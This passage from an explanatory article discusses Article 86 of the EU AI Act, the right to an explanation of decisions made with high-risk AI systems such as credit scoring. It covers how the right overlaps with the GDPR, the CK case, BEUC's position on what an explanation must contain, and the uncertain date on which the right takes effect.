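The high-risk systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, including systems that assess people's credit. Article 86 applies to all of them except systems for critical infrastructure.

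Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person makes the final choice, so it could help someone whose bank manager considered a score along with other evidence. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the right, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, this restriction may limit Article 86's practical effect.

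The two rights also concern different things. Someone could describe the AI system's role by saying that a manager rejected every applicant with a score below 600, without explaining how the system calculated the scores. It is unclear whether the "main elements of the decision" include that calculation. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants the explanation to be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. The Court of Justice emphasised the same purpose in CK's case.

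It is also uncertain when Article 86 takes effect. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. Someone could argue that the right already applies, because the amendment left the wording of Article 86 unchanged and the article is in the chapter on monitoring and remedies, not the one on high-risk systems. A company could answer that it makes little sense to enforce a right that depends on the high-risk category before the rules for that category apply. Until a court or the European Commission settles the matter, people can rely on Article 86 with confidence only from December 2027.
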